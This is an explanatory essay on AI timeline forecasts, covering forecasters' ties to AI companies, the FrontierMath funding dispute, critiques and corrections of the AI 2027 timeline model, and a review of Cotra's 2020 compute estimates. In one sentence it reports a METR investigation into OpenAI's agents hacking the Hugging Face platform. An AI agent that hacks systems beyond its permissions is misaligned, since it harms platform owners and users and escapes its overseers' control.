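Open Philanthropy explained in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it expected to gain more from the partnership than from the work its money paid for. Part of its reasoning was that work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy's belief that transformative AI might come early therefore helped create this tie. It also hoped the partnership would improve its understanding of AI research, which could in turn change its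 beliefs.

The same page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI staff reviewed the page before publication. Karnofsky had relied on Amodei for his 2016 forecast, and Cotra's report later grew out of discussions with both men.

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, with Daniela as president. METR's profile *Holden Karnofsky* disclosed that Karnofsky, an unpaid adviser to METR, was married to her and had a financial interest in both companies through her. In 2024 he left Open Philanthropy for a think tank, explaining in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking. By late 2025 he was working at Anthropic.

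### Where the other forecasters went

Carlsmith, who had estimated the brain's computation for Open Philanthropy, left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he listed ways the job might distort his judgment. He worried that a company could become an echo chamber, and that a salary or shares could make him less willing to harm its business. He took some comfort from having published many of his main views about AI before he joined.

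He decided to accept shares for the time being, partly because he could donate some of the proceeds. According to a comment below his post, Anthropic matches donations from relatively early employees 3:1 on up to half of their shares, so if one of them donates $1 million in shares, the company adds $3 million. The charities that receive this money, and the people who work for them, also benefit when Anthropic's value rises.

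Another Anthropic employee in the discussion thought the shares biased them far less than their friendships, their secure, high-status job and the feeling of being an insider. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them.

Cotra joined METR, where she assesses the risk of losing control of advanced AI. She had led Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety programme in 2024 and worked on its AI strategy in 2025, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. Davidson moved to Forethought, a research non-profit, in early 2025. Of the three people whose work is on Open Philanthropy's main list of timelines work, only Carlsmith joined an AI company.

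Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and, according to Fortune (2024), left in April 2024. He had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly, according to an interview quoted in *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*.

The journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and in a LessWrong thread started by simeon_c, he estimated that the equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said that it wouldn't take equity from people who had refused to sign.

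In April 2025, Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett, all from Epoch AI, announced Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces where developers can train AI systems. Its stated aim is to automate the whole economy. All three had published work on AI timelines and now stood to profit if AI learned to do people's jobs.

### The FrontierMath dispute

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Epoch AI had paid mathematicians to write the problems and told them to keep the problems secret. Many of these mathematicians didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the work.

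On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, without mentioning that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions.

The arrangement became widely known in January 2025 through a post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Besiroglu, replying for Epoch AI, said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing who was paying or what data the funder could see, and that it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only a "verbal agreement".

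Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave the terms soon afterwards. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still completing. Epoch AI needed permission to name OpenAI. It had asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 launch. Epoch AI also said the agreement had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. This fits Besiroglu's account if the contract kept secret only the company's name and its access to the problems and solutions. He said Epoch AI had told some, but not all, of the mathematicians about the sponsorship.

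Epoch AI didn't say how much OpenAI paid. One reader used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. That estimate assumed about 1,000 problems, more than three times as many as OpenAI commissioned.

Critics thought the access mattered even if OpenAI kept its promise, because a company that can run a test whenever it likes can try it on many small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. Some contributors may have thought their work would help warn the world about dangerous AI, when it could also help a company build it faster. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide o3's development. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the company's score but said in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing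 the model on the withheld problems.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started, and to publish such agreements. OpenAI also commissioned a harder set of 50 problems, and Epoch AI put 20 of them in a private holdout set, according to its *Epoch impact report 2025*. That is 40% of the problems, compared with a sixth of the original 300. In early 2025, Meeri, a contractor on FrontierMath, complained that Epoch AI's summary of its funding still didn't mention OpenAI, though the current version does.

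The FrontierMath dispute shows that Epoch AI had accepted a contract that let a company decide what Epoch could disclose, but not that the company's money changed a forecast date. Besiroglu and Barnett had published the Direct Approach in 2023, more than a year before the FrontierMath announcement, and its median was already in the early 2030s.

### Funding and access in 2026

Epoch AI still works for AI companies. Its *Our funding* lists two projects for OpenAI and one for Google DeepMind in 2026, and earlier work for xAI and Anthropic. Coefficient Giving remains its largest donor. Epoch AI publishes the size of donations but not what companies pay for its work, so readers can't calculate what share of its income comes from the industry.

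When choosing partners, Epoch AI considers whether it will keep full editorial control over what it publishes. It also invests part of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that any gains would come when its work matters most. These investments give it a stake in AI companies' success, though it made them because it thought AI might become very important.

METR has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it does use large amounts of free computing from these companies, provided as tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of their models. Companies also give it access to unreleased models. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy for information, from public to restricted even within METR.

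A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw this access, which gives METR a reason to avoid offending developers. But METR's *Featured Research* includes its unflattering August 2026 investigation of how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

### How closeness could change a forecast

Ties to AI companies could affect forecasts by giving forecasters earlier information. A researcher who sees a new model six months before its release should change their forecast about six months before outsiders with similar views, who should catch up after the release. A head start of a few months can't easily explain why forecasts stay decades apart for years. Inside information should also lead some forecasters to predict later dates, since companies have disappointing results too.

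Forecasters may also absorb their colleagues' optimism. If so, their predicted dates should get earlier after they join a company, even without new evidence, and stay earlier than outsiders' dates when everyone has the same information. A spouse or housemate could have the same effect.

If money or access influences forecasts, a forecaster's predictions should change when they gain or lose a stake. The direction of that change is less clear, because predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon may help a company raise money but may also persuade governments to regulate it.

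A simpler explanation for short timelines among AI company employees is that people who already expect advanced AI soon have more reason to work at these companies. If so, their timelines should have been short before they joined and changed little afterwards.

### Before and after the moves

Several forecasters gave dates on both sides of a change in their ties:

| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Change | Later forecast |
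|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | At least 10% by 2036 (2016) | Joined OpenAI's board in 2017 | More than 10% by 2036, median about 2060 (2021) |
| Karnofsky | Median about 2060 (2021) | At Anthropic by late 2025 | Median about 2031 (late 2025) |
| Kokotajlo | Median about 2030 (2021) | Joined OpenAI in 2022 | Median about 2027 (2023) |
| Erdil | Median about 2063 (2023) | Co-founded Mechanize in 2025 | Median about 2045 (2025) |

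Kokotajlo's 2023 forecast and both of Erdil's were for AI that could do remote work, and the others were for transformative AI. Erdil published his forecast of 2045 at about the time he started Mechanize, so it doesn't clearly reflect his view after starting the company.

Karnofsky's time on the OpenAI board is the best evidence against a strong effect from close ties to AI companies. He gave almost the same near-term probability before and after it, and he said his 2021 forecast broadly described what he had thought for several years. During that time he was also engaged to the sister of an OpenAI researcher, and he had lived with that researcher and one other. If he had gained much inside information or absorbed much optimism from people at OpenAI, his median should have moved to well before 2060. But Amodei was already advising him in 2016, so there is no forecast from before he had any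 such ties.

Karnofsky's later change is harder to interpret. His median moved about 29 years earlier between 2021 and late 2025. AI researchers' combined date for machines doing every task moved 17 years earlier over a shorter period, between the 2022 survey and the one they answered in December 2024. So most of his change may reflect evidence that everyone saw. The remaining 12 years could come from another year of AI progress, better information, his colleagues or his family's financial interest, and his dates alone can't show how much each contributed.

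Cotra moved her median forecast ten years earlier between 2020 and 2022, while she worked for Open Philanthropy, so forecasters could change their estimates considerably without working at an AI company.

Kokotajlo looks more like a case of selection. He expected AI by about 2030 before he joined OpenAI, and his forecast moved up by only about three years while he was there. If his shares had caused his short timeline, it should have lengthened once he was willing to give them up. Instead, he co-wrote *AI 2027* the following year. By then he had other reasons to keep predicting early AI, including his public reputation, but they were unrelated to OpenAI's money.

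### When insiders have reason to expect AI sooner

People close to the companies may expect AI sooner because they understand it better. The domain experts in the 2022 tournament predicted events in AI more accurately than the superforecasters did, as did Cotra in her forecast of training costs. One participant in the debate about Open Philanthropy's record said its advisers had earned unusually high returns by betting that AI would progress faster than market prices implied. If so, their financial stake came at least partly from a correct belief about AI.

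However, good forecasts about the next few years don't show that insiders are right about AI replacing most workers. Outsiders also can't check evidence covered by a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic has publicly predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, comparing it to a country of geniuses in a data centre, so that forecast can soon be tested.

Forecasters with ties to the industry don't always predict early dates. Karnofsky gave a median of 2060 in the year his wife co-founded Anthropic. Erdil's median was still about 20 years away when he started a company to automate the economy.

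## AI 2027 and the limits of sensitivity analysis run by a model's authors, 2025–2026

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which an AI company automates its coding in March 2027 and AI surpasses people at almost everything soon afterwards. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, released a timeline model alongside it. Critics soon examined the model's code in detail, so readers can compare what its authors had checked with what they had missed.

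Kokotajlo had a timeline in mind before the model was finished. In episode 50 of Filan's podcast AXRP (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the dates in *AI 2027* matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, partly because of the model, and Lifland's was 2030.

### How the model extends METR's trend

METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives AI systems the same tasks. A system's time horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. That trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The employee's month-old forecasts for software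 already felt "much too conservative".

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used METR's trend to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. This is an AI system that does any coding task as well as a leading AI company's best engineer, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies for every engineer it employs. They used a stricter time horizon, the length of task that a system completes 80% of the time. The longest at the time was 15 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

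They also settled on a doubling time of four and a half months. METR's data suggested about seven months since 2019 but only three and a half since the start of 2024. They then had to guess how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic said 1.5 months of work. Lifland said ten years, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

The last choice was the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance and Jurkovic a 40% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Both put most of the remaining probability on a constant doubling time.

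Lifland preferred a second, more complicated model. It starts when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and then adds the months needed to close seven remaining gaps, such as handling huge codebases or working without automatic feedback. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied professional forecasters who entered their own estimates. These were the median dates:

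| Forecaster | Time horizons only | RE-Bench and gaps | Overall judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| FutureSearch | None | 2032 | 2033 |

The FutureSearch forecasters used the same model structure as Lifland and Jurkovic but got a date four or five years later, much as Cotra's model gave a later date with superforecasters' inputs. FutureSearch's median estimates for the seven gaps add up to about 75 months of progress at the 2024 rate, compared with 43 for Lifland and 33 for Jurkovic.

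### Ten times the first doubling

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less, the first n doublings take:

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10T. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value.

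The table shows how long each curve takes to reach the required horizon, leaving out the rest of the model:

| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

A Reddit user set the starting horizon in the published code to 15 nanoseconds, cutting it by a factor of 60 billion. A cut that large delays the steady curve by more than 13 years but the accelerating curve by only eight months. The most likely date was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035, presumably because fewer than half the runs used the accelerating curve.

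With Lifland's ten-year requirement, using the accelerating curve halves the predicted wait, as does using METR's faster measured trend instead of its slower one. The choice of curve therefore mattered as much as the choice between METR's two trends, and the right curve couldn't be determined from the data.

In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, but one gives an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gives a horizon of a few months.

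### titotal's critique and the replies

titotal objected that a curve guaranteed to reach infinity within a few years needed strong support. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and his colleagues accepted the arithmetic. But they said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy a doubling is depends on what AI can already do. This deals with the nanosecond example, but it assumes that doublings do get easier, which was the point in dispute.

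They gave two reasons why the curve might accelerate. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. Long projects also depend on planning and noticing mistakes, skills that carry over between projects better than specialised knowledge does. By December 2025, they thought they should have given the accelerating curve more than 45%.

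titotal asked what could cause the late doublings. On the model's median settings, AI would go from tasks that take a person 1,000 years to tasks that take 10,000 years in about five weeks, too short a time for much new data or computing power. The model counts the speed-up from AI doing research separately, so that can't be the explanation either.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later argued that acceleration had already begun for software tasks that are easy to check, because an AI can keep finding and fixing its own errors. This argument applies less to work without reliable tests, where, according to the post, poor judgment limits AI.

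Lifland dropped one of the original arguments for acceleration, which was actually evidence against it. Lifland and Jurkovic had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training than they used to. If so, models were finished further apart than they were released, and recent progress was slower than a graph of release dates suggests.

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past. It implied that AI tools had made research slower in 2022 than it would have been without them, which contradicted the forecasters' own estimates. The cause was a programming error. Lifland had estimated that AI multiplied the speed of research by 1.1 in 2025 and would multiply it by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. Halfway there, the code used √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. He had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9.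 Fixing this moved the median nine months later.

Another complaint was that the code never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores in the write-up. The forecasters had entered their own dates instead. titotal first accused them of leaving these dates out of the write-up, then found the dates in a table and apologised. The authors said they had adjusted the fitted result by judgment, and they made this clearer.

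They did apologise for a graph that Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had shared as new AI systems came out. Its curve looked like the model's forecast but didn't come from the model, and it made each doubling 15% easier instead of 10%. The authors later found a bug in the graph too. They argued that the graph had understated their case, because a typical run of the model predicted slower progress in 2025 and would have made the new systems' results look further ahead of schedule.

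*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* agreed that the gaps were worth probing but argued that in several places titotal demanded too close a match with past data. With 11 noisy points, a good fit to the past doesn't prove much. titotal made a similar point by drawing six curves, each with a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the data. The curves, none of which titotal endorsed, put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

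### Which way the corrections moved the date

The AI Futures Project paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. Correcting the problems they found, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Lifland had listed an earlier round of changes, mostly inspired by Johnson, and the effect of each. The largest change accounted for research getting harder as the easy ideas are used up, which made the simpler model's forecast 13 months later. Three others added between one and five months, two made no difference, and one made the forecast a month earlier.

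Random mistakes should have made the date too late about as often as too early. These leaned strongly toward early dates, as critics of this community would expect. But mistakes of that kind were also more likely to be found, because people who think a forecast is too early have more reason to look for them. Lifland said he had tried not to choose inputs that supported his existing beliefs, but "of course probably implicitly did to some extent".

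### The rebuilt model and the medians since

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the original. With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Three other changes added about a year each: slower growth in computing power and staff, the computing power that experiments use, and a set of revised inputs. The authors wrote that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had.

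The new model also forecasts a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder, which is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo reran the model with steady doubling in place of the accelerating curve, and his date moved five years later, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, steady doubling gave 2030. The forecast date still depended heavily on the curve, but it also depended heavily on the measured doubling time.

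Then the dates moved earlier again, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains:

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 (automated coder) | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 (automated coder) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

METR's newer measurements had led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though no measurement shows which figure is right.

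By August 2026, the AI Futures Project described "huge weaknesses" in its reliance on time horizons. Nobody knew how long a horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and disagreement about the curve could lead to vastly different predictions. The project added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers (coding uplift). All three methods gave similar dates, and the overall forecast moved slightly earlier.

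Kokotajlo thought the agreement justified somewhat more confidence. However, the three methods share the rest of the model, and the same people chose the inputs. A simplified version of the uplift method shows how much depends on those choices. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. But he put the lowest plausible speed-up at 4%. Starting there, the gain needs 8.9 doublings, and the date is spring 2030.

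### How events compared with the story

The authors also compared *AI 2027* with actual events. In April 2026, they used a pace of about 65% of the story's. In August, they estimated 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They calculated that at 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The two grades aren't fully comparable. For the August grade, the authors removed some older predictions, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025, and changed how they estimated the speed-up from AI. Their estimate of the speed-up was a judgment, and it was well below the story's figure partly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

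The AI 2027 authors thought the chapter on early 2026, called "Coding Automation", had held up very well. AI 2027 also put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, close to the seven months the authors later measured. The chapter on mid-2026 was less accurate. China had apparently not merged its AI projects, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not have the level of security the story had given its leading company. The largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, which hadn't grown at all in the survey the authors had chosen.

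Even 65% was a good result for a story that many readers found absurdly fast. But it mostly tests the part of the story before AI takes over AI research, and the most dramatic predictions come after that.

### Changing one input or all of them

A one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis changes one input and leaves the others at the author's best guess. Epoch AI tested Davidson's takeoff model this way. The method misses cases where one input determines how much another matters. Raising the required horizon from 1.5 months to ten years adds only eight months with the accelerating curve but 28 months with steady doubling, so the requirement looks unimportant if the analysis keeps the accelerating curve fixed.

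A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and works out how much of the spread in the results each one causes. The share due to input X alone is:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Y is the result, Var is the variance, and E[Y | X] is the average result for a given value of X when everything else is free to vary. The two curves and two requirements give results of 29, 37, 45 and 73 months. If all four are equally likely, the curve accounts for 61% of the variance and the requirement for 29%. The rest comes from the interaction between them, which a test that varies one input at a time cannot measure.

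The statistician Andrea Saltelli, who helped develop these methods, and Paola Annoni used geometry in 2010 to show how little one-at-a-time tests cover. If each input ranges between a low and a high value, two inputs span a square and ten span a ten-dimensional cube. The points tested one at a time all lie within the largest ball that fits inside the square or cube. With two inputs, that ball is a circle covering 79% of the square, but with ten it fills 0.25% of the cube.

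Lifland and Jurkovic varied most inputs together over thousands of random runs, as Davidson had, but they assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take exactly 10% less time than the last. At 5%, reaching a ten-year horizon would have taken 51 months instead of 37, and at 15% it would have taken 28. When Lifland later let this rate vary, his median moved by only a month, probably because faster and slower rates roughly cancelled out.

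Saltelli and colleagues went further in 2013 with what they called sensitivity auditing. An auditor looks for unstated assumptions and checks whether the modellers have made the uncertainty look smaller or larger than it is. titotal's critique was an informal audit of this sort. titotal found problems in the code and the write-up that changing the inputs would not have revealed.

### When many teams analyse the same data

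Experiments in other fields show how much results can vary with the analyst. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues reported in 2018 that 29 teams had used one dataset to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant effect. The estimated odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for lighter-skinned players. The analysts' prior beliefs didn't explain the differences.

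In 2022, Nate Breznau and colleagues published a larger experiment, in which 73 teams examined whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. About a quarter of the estimates showed a significant fall in support, 17% showed a significant rise, and the rest showed no clear effect. Breznau and colleagues recorded each team's choices, but these explained less than 5% of the variation, and the teams' earlier opinions also explained little.

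George Borjas and Breznau later reanalysed that experiment and reached a different conclusion about opinions. Teams that favoured immigration tended to choose statistical models that produced more positive effects. The influence of prior beliefs was therefore hard to detect even with dozens of teams whose opinions were on record. A critic of a single timeline model has much less information. An early date could reflect its author's expectations, or it could be one of many answers that competent people would get from the same evidence.

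### What authors can't check alone

When authors run their own sensitivity analysis, they choose which values to test. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that RE-Bench scores would level off at about 2.0 and reported that changing this ceiling made little difference. They had tested ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25, all above their target score of 1.5. titotal pointed out that with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target.

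New inputs also don't change a model's structure. Cotra changed the weights on her anchors but kept the anchors, and thousands of runs of the *AI 2027* code all included the same programming error. The five-year shift in December came mostly from structural changes.

One person's estimates can also all be wrong in the same direction. FutureSearch's forecasters gave longer estimates than Lifland for six of the seven gaps, which suggests a general difference in outlook more than separate disagreements about each gap. The model allowed for the gaps to be all harder or all easier than expected, but it centred that range on each forecaster's own guesses.

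Rerunning a model with an outsider's inputs is the easiest safeguard, but it can miss flaws. *The practical value of flawed models* describes setting the chance of the accelerating curve to almost zero before titotal's critique appeared, because the curve looked suspicious. This did not reveal a number of other flaws that titotal found by studying the code and the write-up in detail.

Authors can also commit to inputs before they see the results. Lifland tried this by estimating how much easier long doublings are than short ones without knowing what his answers implied. When he compared hours with weeks, his answer meant that each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, but when he compared weeks with years, the figure was 30%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months at 7% and after 15 months at 30%. He chose 8%, partly because 30% fitted past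 data badly and looked too aggressive beside other trends, so he still made his final choice after seeing the consequences. The AI Futures Project said that its forecasters did their best not to look at results while choosing inputs for the August 2026 update, except that Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's results before setting his inputs for that method.

Paying critics worked better. The AI Futures Project spent $1,000 in total and learned of problems that shifted its simpler model's results by more than two years. But titotal wrote the critique in their spare time, and it came out two months after the story had reached almost a million people. The FutureSearch forecasters worked on the model before publication, but they filled in a structure somebody else had designed. Nobody has yet given METR's data to dozens of teams with different expectations about AI, recorded those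 expectations, and let each team build its own model.

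## How the 2020 model's inputs compare with what happened by 2026

Readers can check part of Cotra's 2020 report without waiting for transformative AI, because the report gave figures for budgets, chip prices and algorithms that could soon be measured.

### Money and computing power

Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. Epoch AI estimated about $400 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $490 million for xAI's Grok 4, which both came out that year. Her figure was therefore about twice the higher estimate, an error that moved her predicted date earlier.

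She was too cautious about the price of computation. Her 2020 figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, doubling every 2.5 years, reaches 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025. Epoch AI put Grok 4's training at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which works out at roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The two errors nearly cancel, since $1 billion at her price buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. (Hadshar lists a 2025 figure for Cotra about ten times higher, which doesn't fit her starting price and doubling time. At that price, she would have overestimated the largest run about eightfold.)

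Alexander remembered her forecast for the top model of 2025 as almost exactly right. He thought she had assumed that companies were silly not to spend more on computing power and would soon spend more. One of his readers had admired the report in 2020 but doubted that lenders would ever finance data centres on that scale, and now conceded that this doubt was wrong. The superforecasters of 2022 had made a similar mistake.

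Spending had recently been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so the slower growth she assumed after 2025 may also prove cautious.

### Algorithmic progress

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's February 2026 retrospective, attributes most of the error in Cotra's date to algorithmic progress. It quotes her saying that she had spent less time on that part of the model than on any other main part.

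She had two pieces of evidence besides the study of image recognition, which found a halving every 16 months. The time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems had halved every 13 months. Christiano told her that an older study by Grace, covering six fields, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then chose a slower rate, with the requirement halving every two to three and a half years. She reasoned that researchers had worked directly on those narrow benchmarks, but nobody could do that for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to disagree with her adjustment.

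According to Alexander, algorithmic efficiency rose by about 200% a year, rather than the 30% Cotra assumed. At that rate, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved every seven or eight months. He thinks her estimate was too low because she based it on image recognition, where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements, while the most advanced AI systems still had plenty of room to improve.

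The true rate is still uncertain. In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the computation needed for a given level of language modelling halved every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a halving time of two months. But that estimate is for reproducing abilities that an AI system already has, which developers can do with help from existing systems, whereas Cotra needed the rate for an ability that no system had.

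*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to explain the gains one improvement at a time, and finds that some are small. It attributes a factor of two or three to designs that use only part of the network for each word, less than 1.5 to five other changes combined, and perhaps two to further tricks. These multiply to at most about nine, or two years of threefold annual improvement. Other kinds of improvement may account for the rest, but nobody has a complete list.

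| Input | Cotra's value | Later estimate | Effect of her error on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $1 billion | About $500 million | Earlier |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | About 10¹⁸ | Later |
| Computation in the largest run in 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Almost none |
| Time for the training requirement to halve | 2–3.5 years | About 8 months (5–14) | Later |
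| Computation of a transformative model compared with the brain | Ten times as much | No measurement | Unknown |

### Rerunning the simplified calculation

In the simplified version of Cotra's model, chips and algorithms each supplied 0.4 doublings a year, so closing the millionfold gap, or about 20 doublings, took 25 years. If the requirement halves every year instead, the total is 1.4 doublings a year and the wait is about 14 years:

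| Training requirement halves every | Date in the simplified case |
|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 2045 |
| 16 months | 2037 |
| 14 months | 2036 |
| 12 months | 2034 |
| 8 months | 2030 |
| 5 months | 2027 |

Epoch AI's range alone covers 2027 to 2036. These dates assume that a developer will spend $100 billion on one training run, still far more than the estimates for 2025.

They also assume that algorithms can keep improving. Cotra capped this improvement for each anchor, at a thousandfold by 2100 for the medium-horizon one. If we keep that limit, halving the requirement every year doesn't change the date. Algorithms reach their thousandfold improvement by 2030, but the remaining thousandfold still has to come from cheaper chips, which takes until 2045. Her limit was therefore as important as her rate in this version of the model. In the full model, rising budgets would close some of the gap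 sooner.

At a threefold improvement a year, developers would have used up the whole thousandfold gain by late 2026. At the slow end of Epoch AI's range, they would have achieved only about a fortyfold gain by then.

### Whether one parameter explains the date

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold in Epoch AI's data. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

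The 3.6 figure may be too high. Cotra's trends after 2025 combine to give growth of only about 2.5 times a year, the same as in Davidson's model. The faster spending growth in her model before 2025 could explain the difference. The figure could also be a mistake, since Alexander gives 3.6 as Epoch AI's figure for growth in computing power alone, without better algorithms.

He supports his diagnosis with John Crox's 2025 rerun of Davidson's model, which he says gives AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. Those numbers alone gave late 2034, and Crox's guess about how much research AI could already automate moved the date to 2030. Faster algorithmic progress and computing growth therefore explain much of the gap between Cotra's date and the dates people gave in 2026, but not the last few years of it.

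Alexander also lists what Cotra got right. AI improved mainly because developers used more computing power, and better algorithms multiplied the effect of that power, as her model assumed. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had objected that the model depended on chips continuing to get cheaper for decades. Alexander thinks this objection hardly matters if AGI comes before chips stop getting cheaper, but he credits Nostalgebraist with noticing that the forecast for algorithms relied on one paper about image recognition.

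Some of Cotra's less formal predictions also look good. In 2020, she thought AI trained on short tasks could probably automate over 5% of the economically valuable work people did, or make that work much more efficient. She suggested rewarding coding models when their programs ran and passed tests, a method that AI companies later used widely.

Alexander is less convincing about horizon length because he compares two different quantities. METR's horizons measure how long tasks take people, while Cotra's measure how much experience each training data point contains. He concludes from METR's measurements that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out, because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds. But models that learned largely by predicting the next word can now do tasks that take people hours. If anything, this suggests that training on short horizons can produce more capable models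 than Cotra expected, although developers now also train models on longer tasks.

Yudkowsky had predicted that some new approach would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander saw no such change by 2026. Developers had started letting models compute for longer before answering, but he considered this too small a change to count.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never required anything bigger. In his 2021 essay, he wrote that a modest advance within deep learning would be enough if it cut the computation needed faster than Cotra's trend did. Alexander then slightly revised the passage. Yudkowsky also said that in the 2010s he had foreseen the particular methods behind the new systems and kept quiet so that nobody would pursue them. Readers can't check this claim from the essay.

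### The comparison with the brain

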